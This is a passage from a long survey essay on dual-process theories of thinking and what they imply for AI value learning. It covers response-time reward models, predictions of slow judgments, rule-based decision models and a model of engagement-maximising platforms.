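Other researchers have found the same pattern with other problems. De Neys reports it for the bat-and-ball problem, in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. He also reports it for sharing money and for moral dilemmas such as whether to kill one person to save five. People who accept the killing after reflection usually accepted it immediately. In one of the largest studies of reasoning errors, by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, time pressure and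 similar constraints lowered accuracy on a wide range of classic problems from 62% to 52%, so deliberation helped, but people reached most of the correct answers without it.

Sceptics have two good replies. First, *Intuitive Logic Revisited* calls for unusually strong evidence that people have an intuitive grasp of logic, and says researchers should rule out effects of the wording and content of particular problems. De Neys himself allows that people may be responding to surface features that usually accompany a valid conclusion. Second, no deadline can exclude all deliberation, because dual-process theories do not specify how many seconds of thought count as slow. De Neys admits that experiments can therefore never refute exclusivity outright.

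*Slower is not always better* found that correct answers to the bat-and-ball problem take longer than incorrect ones. But a slow correct answer may come from someone who calculated from the beginning and never considered the intuitive answer, 10 cents, so the delay does not show that System 2 overrode that answer.

Peysakhovich's agents incur a cost when they override System 1, but most people in these experiments who ended up with the considered answer had given it from the start, so they had no first response to override. When people did change their answers, they corrected about three for each one they spoiled on the problems about engineers and boxers, and fewer than two on the problems about premises and conclusions. Second thoughts seem to help most with giving reasons. In a later study, people who had the right answer at once often struggled to justify it, but could usually do so after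 thinking. Researchers can score answers to logic problems as right or wrong, which they can't do with choices between snacks.

### One value signal or two

Peysakhovich's two systems differ in patience, and for a few years brain scans seemed to show such a division directly. In 2004 Samuel McClure and colleagues scanned 14 people while they chose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. When one of the payments was available the same day, activity rose in regions associated with emotion and reward, including the ventral striatum. Parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex were active whatever the delay, and were relatively more active when people chose to wait. McClure and colleagues interpreted this as competition between an impatient system and a patient one.

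A simpler explanation is that such a region merely registers how much an offer is worth. It would then also respond more strongly to immediate payments, because people discount delayed money. In 2007 Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher tested this by asking people to choose between a fixed $20 immediately and larger sums that varied in size and delay. They used each person's choices to work out how much the delayed sums were worth to that person.

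Kable and Glimcher found that activity in the ventral striatum, and in two of the other regions that McClure and colleagues had assigned to the impatient system, followed the value implied by a person's own choices, whether that person was patient or impatient. For example, if someone's choices showed that $40 in a month was worth $31 to them today, activity in these regions matched the $31 value. If the regions belonged to an impatient system, they should have responded as though the $40 were worth far less, perhaps $10.

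Each study scanned fewer than 20 people, but the second still removes the main reason for placing System 1 in the ventral striatum. It also agrees with Daw and colleagues' finding that habit and planning both affect the signal there. Two processes could still contribute to a common value. But an observer who could read that value perfectly would learn something like V₂ + ψV₁, the sum that Peysakhovich's agents maximise, and would still have to work out how much of it came from each system.

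Other brain research supports a division between automatic and controlled processing. In a commentary published with De Neys's article, Shiffrin, Schneider and Logan point out that a stroke in the right parietal cortex can severely damage controlled processing while sparing automatic processing. Scans also show that activity in control regions declines as people practise a task. These findings are about how people carry out a task, and don't establish whether the two kinds of processing have different goals.

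### Features that come apart

The older theories describe System 1 as fast, effortless, unintentional and hard to control, and System 2 as the opposite. David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in 2018 that these features do not always occur together, so observing one does not reliably reveal the rest. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* recounts their analysis of the bat-and-ball problem. People cannot control their first answer, 10 cents, since no experiment has found a way to make 8 or 13 cents come to mind instead. Yet the answer is intentional, because it occurs only to someone who is trying to solve the problem.

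Sherman and Klein, in another commentary on De Neys, give everyday examples of processes that have features of both types. An experienced driver needs little effort to drive but still does it on purpose. Alcohol weakens people's ability to suppress racial bias, which suggests a controlled process, but the same ability often operates during tests designed to measure automatic reactions. Sherman and Klein recommend measuring each process separately, without sorting it into one of two types, and ask what purpose the two types serve if neither responses nor features can distinguish them.

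In the best-known defence of the two types, *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013), the psychologists Evans and Stanovich argue that critics attack a generic theory as if it represented all the others. They concede that some of the criticisms have force against some theories. In their own default-interventionist version, the second type of process relies on working memory and supports hypothetical thinking. Speed and the other listed features are typical of one type or the other but do not define it. When Melnikoff and Bargh renewed the criticism, Pennycook and colleagues replied similarly in *The Insidious Number Two* (2018) that their critics had targeted a view that contemporary theorists explicitly reject.

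This defence is reasonable, but it supports value learning less than the older theories seemed to. As Bago and De Neys stress, Evans and Stanovich do not define either kind of processing by whether its answers are correct. A process can also require working memory without being patient or serving the goals that a person would endorse.

It is also uncertain how errors from intuition are distributed. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* (2025) notes that dual-process theories classify processes by speed and control, which leaves open whether intuition is noisy. Errors on the bat-and-ball problem are very uniform, and in the data of *Slower is not always better*, 259 of the 274 wrong answers were the intuitive one. An observer who assumed noisy rationality, in which people choose better options more often, would conclude that such a popular answer was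 the best one.

### When people start and stop thinking

De Neys raises a problem for exclusivity that does not depend on deadlines. If only System 2 can produce the considered answer, a person relying on System 1 cannot notice that a better answer exists, because System 2 would already have to be running to find it. A third system that compared the two answers would face the same problem, since it would also need System 2's answer first. Running both systems all the time would use the effort that a fast system is supposed to save.

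His solution is to let System 1 produce both answers. Each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1, and the person's uncertainty is

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

where I₁ and I₂ are the two strengths. System 2 starts when U rises above a threshold and stops when U falls below it. Take a dieter whose urge to eat a donut has a strength of 0.8 and whose urge to leave it has a strength of 0.3, with a threshold of 0.7. U is 0.5, so the dieter eats without deliberating. If the urge to leave the donut were 0.6, U would be 0.8 and deliberation would begin.

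By deliberating, the dieter might suppress the urge to eat until it fell to 0.2, which would lower U to 0.6, and the dieter would not eat the donut. But people also use deliberation to justify what they are already inclined to do. A good excuse might raise the urge to 0.95, which would make U 0.65, and the dieter would stop thinking and eat the donut.

In this example, both of the dieter's wishes begin in System 1, and System 2 changes their strength. Someone who looked for the dieter's values only in System 2 would find a procedure for settling conflicts that can favour either side. Muehlhauser's planner raised the same difficulty, because it needed a way to rank outcomes before it could plan.

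De Neys calls this a working model, and its formula has problems. Two faint intuitions of 0.1 produce as much uncertainty as two strong ones of 0.9. He suggests multiplying U by both strengths, which would reduce it to 0.01 in the first case and 0.81 in the second. But someone facing an entirely unfamiliar question has no intuitions, so the revised U would be zero and the person would never begin to deliberate. De Neys wants deliberation to start in this case. Another commentator, Miroslav Sirota, adds that people sometimes stop deliberating because they no longer want to think, even though they are as uncertain as before.

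The article drew 34 commentaries from more than 60 researchers. Sherman and Klein objected that nobody could refute the theory if its proponents can always attribute to System 1 a fast version of whatever System 2 does. They also cited studies of memory and stereotyping in which models that start with controlled processing and fall back on automatic responses fitted people's judgments better. Shiffrin and colleagues thought that De Neys had missed the larger picture. They considered any division of the mind into two a crude approximation, but one that has proved useful in this case for over a century. Researchers agree more about exclusivity than they used to. De Neys notes in his reply that Stanovich and Jonathan Evans, two founders of the field, no longer assume it.

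De Neys thinks experiments cannot settle the separate dispute over whether two types of process exist at all. *Reframing Single- and Dual-Process Theories as Cognitive Models* (2021) replies that this is true only while each side argues about defining properties, and that the question becomes worth asking once both sides write down models of how people think.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) revives a single-process account from 2007, partly because it resembles the way language models work. On this account, one network produces both quick and considered judgments, but the considered ones take more steps and bring in more context. In the bat-and-ball problem, reaching the answer of 5 cents takes a longer chain of reasoning than reaching 10. A memory task such as rehearsing digits makes 5 cents harder to reach because it competes with that chain.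 If this is right, an observer who separates fast from slow choices is comparing earlier and later stages of one process, and has no reason to assign them different reward functions.

### Fast answers as an economy

These accounts all describe how two kinds of thinking might interact. In *A rational reinterpretation of dual-process theories*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021) ask why a mind would have two systems "rather than, say, one or 93". They argue that having several systems makes a mind more flexible, but choosing between them takes time and effort.

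Some invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose that half of a person's decisions have 10 units at stake and half have 100, and that a wrong decision loses the whole stake. A fast system takes no effort and is wrong 20% of the time, while a slow system takes 3 units of effort per decision and is wrong 5% of the time. The table gives the average loss per decision, including effort.

| Way of deciding | Small decisions | Large decisions | All decisions |
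|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 2 | 20 | 11 |
| Always slow | 3.5 | 8 | 5.75 |
| Fast for small, slow for large | 2 | 8 | 5 |

Having both systems saves 0.75 units per decision compared with always thinking slowly, so it is worthwhile only if choosing between them takes less than 0.75 units. If every decision were small, the fast system alone would be best. A third, intermediate system that was wrong 12% of the time and used 1 unit of effort would lose 2.2 units on small decisions and 13 on large ones, so this person would never use it. Milli and colleagues find that the best number of systems depends on how variable the environment is and how hard it is to choose between systems. Under a plausible range of conditions, it is best to have a fast system that does not deliberate and a slower, more accurate one that does.

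In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022) derive two processes from an agent that tries to keep the description of its own behaviour short. A commuter who always takes the same road, for example, needs fewer instructions than one who chooses a route each morning. They use this single model to account for findings on self-control, learning from reward, and judgment.

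In the example with stakes, both systems serve the same goals. The person gets a fifth of the small decisions wrong and still does as well as anyone with the same mind could. An observer who explained these mistakes by giving System 1 its own reward function would be attributing a desire the person doesn't have. The same applies to the customer who settles for the third insurance plan on the list.

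These arguments are about what would be efficient, so they do not establish that people's minds work this way. Wanting to save effort also does little to explain why someone would pay a personal trainer to get them out of bed, which makes more sense if they expect to be tempted to stay there. Fast answers also stop being efficient when the world changes, as they did for the heavily trained rats.

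### What value learning needs from psychology

A designer can use a two-system model without believing that the brain contains two systems, much as economists use a single reward function without believing that the brain contains one. Peysakhovich's equations could predict when a dieter will buy kale even if the patient and impatient components turned out to be stages of one process. But the model still has to predict what people do when circumstances change, and each of its assumptions about System 1 needs its own evidence. For example, an experiment showing that a choice was fast does not show that it was impatient or that the person regrets it.

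Many fast responses are the best ones a person has. Shiffrin and colleagues mention an 1899 study of telegraph operators, who began by decoding single dots and dashes and learned with practice to hear whole words and phrases. Trusting only the letters they had spelled out slowly would not improve their work. The correct first answers about engineers and boxers are also good fast responses, and so are some acts of kindness if Rand and colleagues were right about intuition. A rule that discounted every choice from System 1 would discard all of these as well as the choice of the donut.

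Psychologists can help most by showing which changes in circumstances alter a choice. The party guest with the chips may not have noticed how much was gone, may have been too absorbed in conversation to think about it, or may have been giving in to temptation. If the guest stops after someone remarks that the bowl is nearly empty, the guest probably hadn't noticed. A pause in the conversation would help a guest who had been too absorbed to think. Temptation should weaken if the bowl is moved to the other end of the room, and a tempted guest may ask for it to be moved. Each explanation implies a different planner, and an observer could compare them without deciding how many systems the guest has. If the guest keeps eating despite all these changes, the guest may like chips.

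## Experiments that use response times and slow judgments

An observer can also record how long a person takes to choose. If two guests both pick salad over chips, one immediately and the other after a long pause, most people would guess that the first has the stronger preference. Since 2024, several groups have tried to use this idea in reward models, which usually learn only from which option a person picked. These groups mostly use a psychological model with a single decision process. In that model, a quick choice indicates a strong preference, but in a two-system model it may indicate impulse.

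### From evidence to a choice

The drift-diffusion model describes a choice between two options as noisy evidence that builds up until it reaches a threshold. In a choice between salad and chips, evidence for salad counts as positive, evidence for chips counts as negative, and the total starts at zero. In each short interval the total moves by a steady amount, called the drift v, plus a random amount in either direction. The person chooses salad if the total reaches +1/2 first and chips if it reaches −1/2 first. The drift is the value of salad minus the value of chips.

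The chance P of choosing the better option follows from a fact about such random movements. If S is the total so far, the average of exp(−2vS) stays at 1 throughout, because the drift lowers it exactly as fast as the noise raises it. When the person decides, S is 1/2 with probability P and −1/2 otherwise, so

P × exp(−v) + (1 − P) × exp(v) = 1

which gives

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−v))

This is the formula for noisy rationality with σ = 1. An observer who sees only choices cannot tell the two models apart.

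The average time takes one more step. The random movements cancel out on average, so the average final total equals v times the average time. If we code the better option as 1 and the worse one as −1, the final total is always half the choice. The average choice is 2P − 1, which equals tanh(v/2), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Therefore

average time = tanh(v/2) ÷ (2v)

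average choice ÷ average time = 2v

The second line is the familiar rule that speed is distance divided by time.

| Difference in value, v | Better option chosen | Average choice | Average time | Choice ÷ time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.46 | 0.23 | 2 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.12 | 8 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.99 | 0.10 | 10 |

The last two rows are hard to tell apart from choices alone. In a hundred choices, a person with a v of 4 makes about two mistakes and a person with a v of 5 makes about one. The average time falls by 18% from a v of 4 to a v of 5, which is easier to detect.

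Response times can also distinguish between two people from the discussion of noisy rationality who make the same choices, one with a value gap of 1 and σ = 1, the other with a gap of 2 and σ = 2. In the drift-diffusion model, the second person is less cautious, with thresholds at ±1/4. Both pick the better option 73% of the time, but the first takes 0.23 time units on average and the second only 0.06. This method works only if the evidence is equally noisy for everyone, because doubling a person's drift, thresholds and noise together changes neither their choices nor their response times.

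### Simulated response times

An online shop can learn little from the choices of a shopper who skips nearly every product, because the shopper skips a dull product and a hated one almost equally often. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* to explain why response times might help. The shopper should skip the hated product faster than the dull one.

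One study used response times in a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly decides what to ask next. The program had a fixed amount of a person's time to find that person's favourite option, so slow answers left time for fewer questions. For each pair of options, it divided the average choice by the average response time, then fitted a set of preferences to these ratios. After each round, it dropped the options that looked worst.

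The people came from three earlier experiments. In one, 42 people chose between pairs of lotteries over foods. In another, 31 people compared 17 snacks with a fixed reference snack, and in the third, 39 people chose between two snacks at a time. Li and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model to each person's records, generated new choices and times from the fitted model, and ran the program on this generated data instead of the recorded answers. In all three cases, the program named the wrong favourite less often when it used times than when it used only choices. The experiment shows how much response times help if people behave as the model says, with realistic values for how cautious they are and how strongly they feel.

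People spend part of any response time reading the question, and in the fitted models this part averaged between 0.37 and 0.75 seconds. The program did about as well when it treated the whole response time as time spent deciding.

This method averages several answers to the same question, but people who rate images or chatbot answers often see each pair only once. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, replace the averages with predictions. They first estimate, for every question, an average time t and a rough difference in reward q. They then look for the final difference in reward r that makes the following as small as possible on average, where Y is the choice and T is the measured time:

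(Y − (T − t) × q − r × t)²

Without the middle term, training would fit r × t to the choice, and any error in the predicted time would directly cause an error in r. Suppose the true difference is 2 and the thresholds are at ±1, so that average choice divided by average time equals the difference. The average choice is then 0.964 and the average time is 0.482. If the predicted time is 0.40, fitting without the middle term gives 0.964 ÷ 0.40 = 2.41. With the middle term and a rough estimate of 1.8 for the difference, the result is (0.964 − 0.082 × 1.8) ÷ 0.40 = 2.04. Both inputs were off by 10% or more, but the result is off by only 2% because the remaining error depends on the product of the two errors.

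Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for simple reward functions, the error of a choice-only method grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method grows far more slowly. All of their experiments use simulated response times. The most realistic one uses Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 examples of images generated from text. An existing scoring model serves as the true reward, and a drift-diffusion simulation generates both the choices and the response times. Their method recovers the rewards more accurately than training on choices alone or using response times without the correction.

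Annotators work at different speeds for reasons unrelated to their preferences. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only the order of response times within each annotator's work. If an annotator takes 1.2 seconds over one comparison and 2.3 seconds over another, the reward model learns a larger reward gap for the first pair. The method doesn't compare either time with a colleague's 1.7 seconds. It needs no formula linking time to strength of preference, as long as faster answers tend to reflect stronger preferences.

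In simulations, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% of the data to match a standard reward model trained on all of it. The advantage was smallest when a drift-diffusion model generated the answers, because the response times it produces are very noisy. Shuffling the times made the results notably worse, which confirms that the times were useful.

### Annotators who disagree

So far, each simulated dataset has been generated from one set of preferences, or one set per person. Companies that train chatbots usually pool answers from many people, and two papers from May 2026 use response times to account for disagreement among those people.

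Suppose, for example, that 60% of annotators prefer answer A by 2 units and 40% prefer answer B by 5. On average, annotators prefer B by 0.8 units. Yet A wins 53% of the comparisons, because each annotator casts only one vote per comparison, and those with a moderate preference vote for their preferred answer almost as often as those with a strong one. A reward model trained on these votes would rank A above B.

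Dividing the average choice by the average time does not solve this, because the rule works only for one person or for people who agree. In the example, it gives a preference of 0.2 for A. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each answer a weight that depends on its response time. It derives the only smooth weighting that gives the correct average preference for any mixture of preferences. Answers for A count as positive and answers for B as negative. With thresholds at ±1/2, an answer after 0.1 time units has a weight of about 3.0, one after 0.2 about 0.65, and one after 0.4 about 0.03.

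The method works even if nobody answers more than one question and the annotators are anonymous. The thresholds don't have to be known in advance, because the method can estimate them from how rare very short times are. But it assumes that everyone has the same thresholds, so an annotator who is less cautious than the rest will look like someone who cares more, and will gain influence over the average. An accidental click after 0.02 time units would be worse, because it would count as 23, more than seven of the quick answers above combined.

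Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, want a reward model that adapts to each new kind of person. Their model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and it predicts a person's next answer from a few earlier ones without retraining. They prove that a simplified transformer cannot always do this from choices alone, however many it is given, but can if it is also given response times.

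They describe this as a fundamental limit of choice data, which seems too strong to me. Their simplified transformer averages the choices in a fixed way and applies one linear rule to the average. Choices depend on preferences through an S-shaped curve, and no single linear rule can undo that curve for everyone. Dividing by response time straightens the curve. But fitting the noisy-rationality formula to one person's choices with an ordinary statistical program would also recover that person's preferences, given enough varied questions and a known noise level.

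### Recorded response times

Sun and colleagues also tested their approach on recorded response times, using the same 42 people and food lotteries as Li and colleagues. They held back a few participants to stand in for a new type of person and trained GPT-2, a small language model, on the rest. The table compares its accuracy with and without response times. For the recorded data, the model had been given 16 answers from the person concerned.

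| Whose choices the model predicts | Choices only | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people like those in training | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Simulated people of a new type | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Recorded people like those in training | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Recorded people of a new type | 63.1% | 70.5% |

For new people, response times raised accuracy by 18 points in the simulation but by only 7 points in the recorded data. With only four answers, the gain in the recorded data was 2 points. The results from recorded data are the clearest evidence among these studies that real response times carry information about preferences that a few choices do not.

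Echenique and colleagues used a dataset in which 98 people made 13,793 choices between a smaller reward the same day and a reward of 10 after a delay of one day to a year. They estimated each person's preferences from that person's choices and averaged the results to get a target. They then drew up to 5,000 anonymous answers and tried to recover the target from them. A score of 1 means that the estimate weighs money against delay exactly as the target does. The score levelled off at about 0.993 to 0.994 with choices alone and reached 0.998 when response times were added. This improvement matched the theory, but it was small because choices alone already scored close to 1. The target also came from choices, so if the participants were systematically impatient, an estimate that shared their impatience would score well.

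Both of these datasets come from laboratory tasks with short questions. Kaufmann and colleagues also tried MultiPref, a dataset closer to chatbot training, in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers to 5,323 prompts, with four annotations for each comparison. The recorded times did not help on this dataset. Annotators also had to rate the answers in several categories and justify their choice, so the times probably reflected form-filling more than preference. Longer answers also take longer to read, which Kaufmann and colleagues tried to account for by also grouping comparisons by length.

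The same method did work when it used agreement among the four annotators as its measure of strength. Accuracy on a separate benchmark rose by 3 percentage points, and the model needed about 30% fewer comparisons to match the standard one. Using the annotators' own statements that a preference was "clear" or "slight" added only 0.6 points, which could have been chance. But agreement differs from strength of preference, since four people can all have the same slight preference. They can also share the same mistaken intuition, as most people do about Linda the bank teller.

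### Strong preference or impulse

Economists proposed two-system models to explain choices like those in the food and money datasets. If someone instantly takes a smaller reward today over a larger one later, the drift-diffusion model implies that they strongly prefer the smaller reward, whereas under a two-system model the impatient system may have acted before the patient one could influence the choice.

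Suppose again that the guest values salad at 3 and chips at 2, but eats the chips nine times out of ten. Acting on impulse takes 0.1 time units, and on the tenth occasion the guest stops to think and picks salad after 0.5. From the choices alone, noisy rationality implied that the guest values chips 2.2 more than salad. When response times are included, the average choice is 0.8 in favour of chips and the average time is 0.14, so the estimate rises to 0.8 ÷ 0.14 ÷ 2, or about 2.9, which is even further from the guest's true values.

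A careful observer could notice that the simple drift-diffusion model doesn't fit this guest. In that model, a person who faces the same question repeatedly takes equally long on average whichever option they choose, but this guest takes five times as long to choose salad. Moving the thresholds could make the model fit both overall averages, but not the difference in time between the options.

Psychologists have often concluded that one kind of choice is intuitive because people make it faster than another. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, object that speed also depends on how easily people can tell which option they prefer. They analysed two datasets from experiments on choices between options of different value and, after allowing for strength of preference, found no evidence that either type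 of choice was systematically faster. By changing the options on offer, they could also reproduce, remove or reverse the reported link between speed and selfishness.

If giving up $1 brings a stranger $10, a moderately generous person will give quickly and hesitate only before refusing. If giving up $10 brings the stranger $1, the same person will refuse quickly. An experimenter would conclude that people are intuitively generous after running only the first version, and that they are intuitively selfish after running only the second. This criticism applies to studies that compare people's natural speeds. Experiments that impose a deadline avoid it but have the selection problems described earlier.

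*Rethinking fast and slow* (Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues, 2016), a commentary on the paper, defines the first type of process as one that a stimulus triggers autonomously. Like Evans and Stanovich's definition, this one does not depend on speed. It protects dual-process theories from the critique, but it gives an observer who has only choices and response times no way to recognise the first type.

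Krajbich and colleagues warn against inferring one particular cause from a measurement that has several possible causes. I think this critique also applies to reward models that treat a quick answer as a sign of a strong preference, because people can answer quickly out of habit, carelessness or temptation too.

An experiment could separate strong preference from impulse by first making two options equally attractive, then comparing how quickly people choose each one. For a dieter choosing between a donut and a kale smoothie, the experimenter would add a small payment to the smoothie until the dieter picks each about half the time. The drift is then zero, so in the simple model both choices should be equally slow. If the dieter still chooses the donut faster, something other than strength of preference is speeding up that choice.

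That alone would not establish a second system. In a common extension of the drift-diffusion model, the evidence can start closer to one threshold than to the other. A dieter who starts closer to the donut threshold would reach it sooner, even with only one process. In the second stage, the dieter therefore chooses again after ten minutes of thought, or chooses today what to eat next week. The dieter should reverse fast donut choices less often than slow ones if speed reflects a strong preference, and more often if it reflects impulse.

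None of the reward model studies above compared people's quick choices with what the same people chose on reflection. Bago and De Neys's method of asking for two answers would suit this comparison well. Until someone runs such a test on choices that tempt people, a designer who gives quick answers more weight is assuming that those answers are not impulses.

### Collecting slow judgments

A more direct approach is to give people time to think and record what they conclude, but one careful judgment can take hours. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) proposed collecting many fast judgments and a few slow ones, and training a program on both to predict the slow ones. Judgments made after thirty seconds or ten minutes would partly substitute for those that take hours.

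The researchers collected 25,174 judgments from more than 800 people, who worked on two tasks under different time limits. In one task, people made back-of-the-envelope estimates of unfamiliar quantities. In the other, they judged how likely it was that a political statement was true. The researchers tried several standard prediction methods on the data, but concluded that the dataset had serious limitations and that a good test would need further work. Much of their report explains how others could avoid the same mistakes.

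Bago and De Neys's results suggest one reason such a test is hard to build. Only about one answer in ten changed between right and wrong after deliberation, so a program that copied the fast answer would predict the slow one quite well. To learn anything about deliberation, a program would have to predict the answers that changed, and for that it would need many examples of people changing their minds.

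Both tasks were also about facts, so the researchers could check whether thinking helped. They couldn't have done this for a slow judgment about whether to keep to a diet. Even if a program predicted slow judgments perfectly, its designer would still have to decide how much thinking is enough, and whether people's conclusions after an hour deserve more trust than their conclusions after a minute.

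One advantage of the proposal over the methods that use response times is that it needs no theory of how fast and slow thinking interact, because it compares what people say at two points in time. It could therefore provide the examples with known answers that the more successful methods for learning a planner required, as long as one accepts slow judgments as correct.

### Learning people's rules

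An observer might also study the rules people use to make decisions, without dividing their thinking into fast and slow. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) does this for the moral question of which of two patients should receive a kidney. In interviews for an earlier study, people had described using simple rules. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many, and some just counted the features that favoured each patient.

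Their model first edits each feature of a patient, for instance by turning the number of dependents into "none" or "some". It then adds up the edited scores for each patient and converts the difference between the two totals into a probability of choosing one patient over the other. The program learns the editing rules separately for each person, from their choices between pairs of patients. A rule can also depend on another feature, so that years of life gained might matter only for patients without dependents.

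One simulated decision-maker in the paper gives a patient one point for gaining more years of life than the other patient, one for having any dependents, and one for having waited more than six years. Suppose patient A would gain 12 years, has no dependents and has waited 7 years, while patient B would gain 8 years, has three dependents and has waited 2 years. A gets two points and B gets one. The decision-maker adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the difference, so it chooses A 84% of the time. That probability would be the same if B had one dependent instead of three. An ordinary noisy rationality model with a fixed weight per dependent cannot represent this, but the two-stage model recovered the jumps between zero and one dependent and at six years of waiting.

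Cousins and colleagues derive the two-stage form from a few conditions on choices. The order in which someone sees the patients must not matter. The probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C must determine the probability of choosing A over C. Changes to separate features must combine in a regular way, except for features the model treats as context. These conditions are weaker than the consistency axioms behind revealed preference, though people sometimes violate even the first two.

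They tested the model on two existing sets of choices by real people (15 in the first study and 40 in the second) and on simulated decision-makers who followed known rules. The table shows how often several models correctly predicted choices that were not in their training data.

| Model tested by Cousins and colleagues | First study | Second study | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage rules | 90% | 90% | 89% |
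| Fixed weight for each feature (logistic) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Drift-diffusion, using recorded times | 89% | 88% | not run |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the two-stage model was hardly more accurate than fixed weights, and accuracy varied far more between individuals than between the two models. The drift-diffusion model, the only one that used response times, did slightly worse than fixed weights. Again, response times did not improve predictions of deliberate judgments about complicated cases.

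The case for the two-stage model therefore depends on whether its rules describe how people decide. In the model fitted to one participant in the first study, having any dependents mattered much more than having additional ones, past crimes hardly mattered, and years of life gained counted only when a patient had no dependents. The model predicted this person's choices 78% of the time, compared with 76% for fixed weights. These rules are easy to read, and the participant could be asked whether they are right, but Cousins and colleagues leave such user studies to future work.

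Even an accurate rule can be hard to interpret, because different motives can produce the same choices. Someone who ignores the difference between one dependent and three may be saving effort, in which case a helpful system should count the dependents for them. Or they may believe that every parent has an equal claim, in which case counting would override their values. Asking the person to reconsider with the numbers in front of them, or to give a reason, would help distinguish the two. Cousins and colleagues raise a related doubt about their own conditions, which describe how people would ideally like to decide. A system that satisfies these conditions may follow an idealised version of a person instead of the process that person really uses.

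## Online platforms and chatbots: impulsive use and considered wishes

Most ranking algorithms on online platforms treat engagement, such as clicks, likes and viewing time, as a sign that a user wants more of the same. Yet when researchers got people to stop using social media for an experiment, those people did not seem less happy, and some seemed happier. Kleinberg and colleagues offer an explanation with a model in which even a platform that aims only to make its users happy can leave them worse off, because it misreads what they do.

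### A user who keeps scrolling

The model follows a user through a stream of posts or videos. While the user's System 2 is interested, each item is worth v to it on average. After each item, System 2 wants another with probability q, called the span. With probability p, the item appeals to System 1, and the user goes on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness", but "pull" is a plainer word. W, the outside option, is what the user gives up by viewing an item instead of doing something else.

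A visit has two phases, and in the first, System 2 is still interested. The user sees one item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, so the expected number of items is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). Each item brings v and uses up W, so the expected value of this phase is (v − W)/(1 − q). System 1 makes no difference yet, because the user wants to continue anyway.

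Then System 2 has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to System 1. That adds p + p² + p³ + … items, or p/(1 − p), and each one uses up W and brings nothing. Over the whole visit,

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app. It foresees what System 1 will do and stays away if the expected utility is negative.

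Suppose W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.8. System 2 then wants five items on average and gains 0.5 from each. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more tempting.

| Pull, p | Items wanted | Items seen | Utility of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 7.3 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 8, if the user came | −0.5 |

When p is 0.7, the user stays longer than at 0.5 but gets almost no benefit. At 0.75 the user quits. The threshold is a p of about 0.71, where sessions last 7.5 items and are worth exactly zero to the user. A platform that raised p in small steps and tracked session lengths would see them grow steadily until the user went "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only pull varies, the content with the longest sessions always leaves the user with no benefit.

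The platform could not have told from session lengths that anything was wrong. If it had kept p at 0.5 and raised the span from 0.8 to about 0.84, sessions would have grown by the same amount, from 6 items to 7.3, but utility would have risen from 1.5 to 2.2.

People may enjoy the content that grips them, so pull is not always harmful. If v rises with pull, so that v = 1.5 + 0.8p, a visit is worth 2.5 when p is 0, 3.5 when p is 0.5, and 1.7 when p is 0.8. The user quits when p is a little above 0.85. Engagement is a good guide to the value of a visit over the first half of this range and a bad one after that, but the platform sees only that sessions keep getting longer.

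Kleinberg and colleagues show that the most engaging content can be worse for the user for only two reasons: it has more pull on System 1, or it has more span (the user needs more items to be satisfied) and less value per item. The second can happen even to someone with no System 1. For example, if each video takes up time worth 1, a person who wants to mend a tap might need two good videos worth 3 each, for a gain of 4. If the videos were padded and worth 1.5 each, the person might need five, which would make the session longer but reduce the gain to 2.5.

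Engagement therefore tracks welfare when no content has much pull and all of it has about the same value. Suppose p never exceeds 0.05, values stay within 0.02 of 1.5, and sessions with the best content last six items. A visit to the best possible platform is then worth about 3, and by the theorem, a visit to a platform that maximises engagement is worth at most 0.32 less.

A platform needs other evidence to learn whether it is in this situation. It could ask users how long they had meant to stay. If they wanted 5 items and saw 7.3, the extra 2.3 imply a p of 0.7. It could insert pauses, which should make little difference to people who are still interested but let the others leave. It could also count visitors as well as minutes, because long sessions combined with a shrinking number of visitors suggest a lot of pull. Each inference assumes the model is roughly right about what a pause or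 a visit means. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that data alone cannot establish that it is.

The number of recommendations on the screen also affects which system makes the choice. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of appealing to System 1, a single thumbnail usually leaves the choice to System 2, but with ten there is a 65% chance that at least one appeals to System 1. But a longer menu also gives System 2 better options, so the best length depends on the content.

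### Inferring value from return visits

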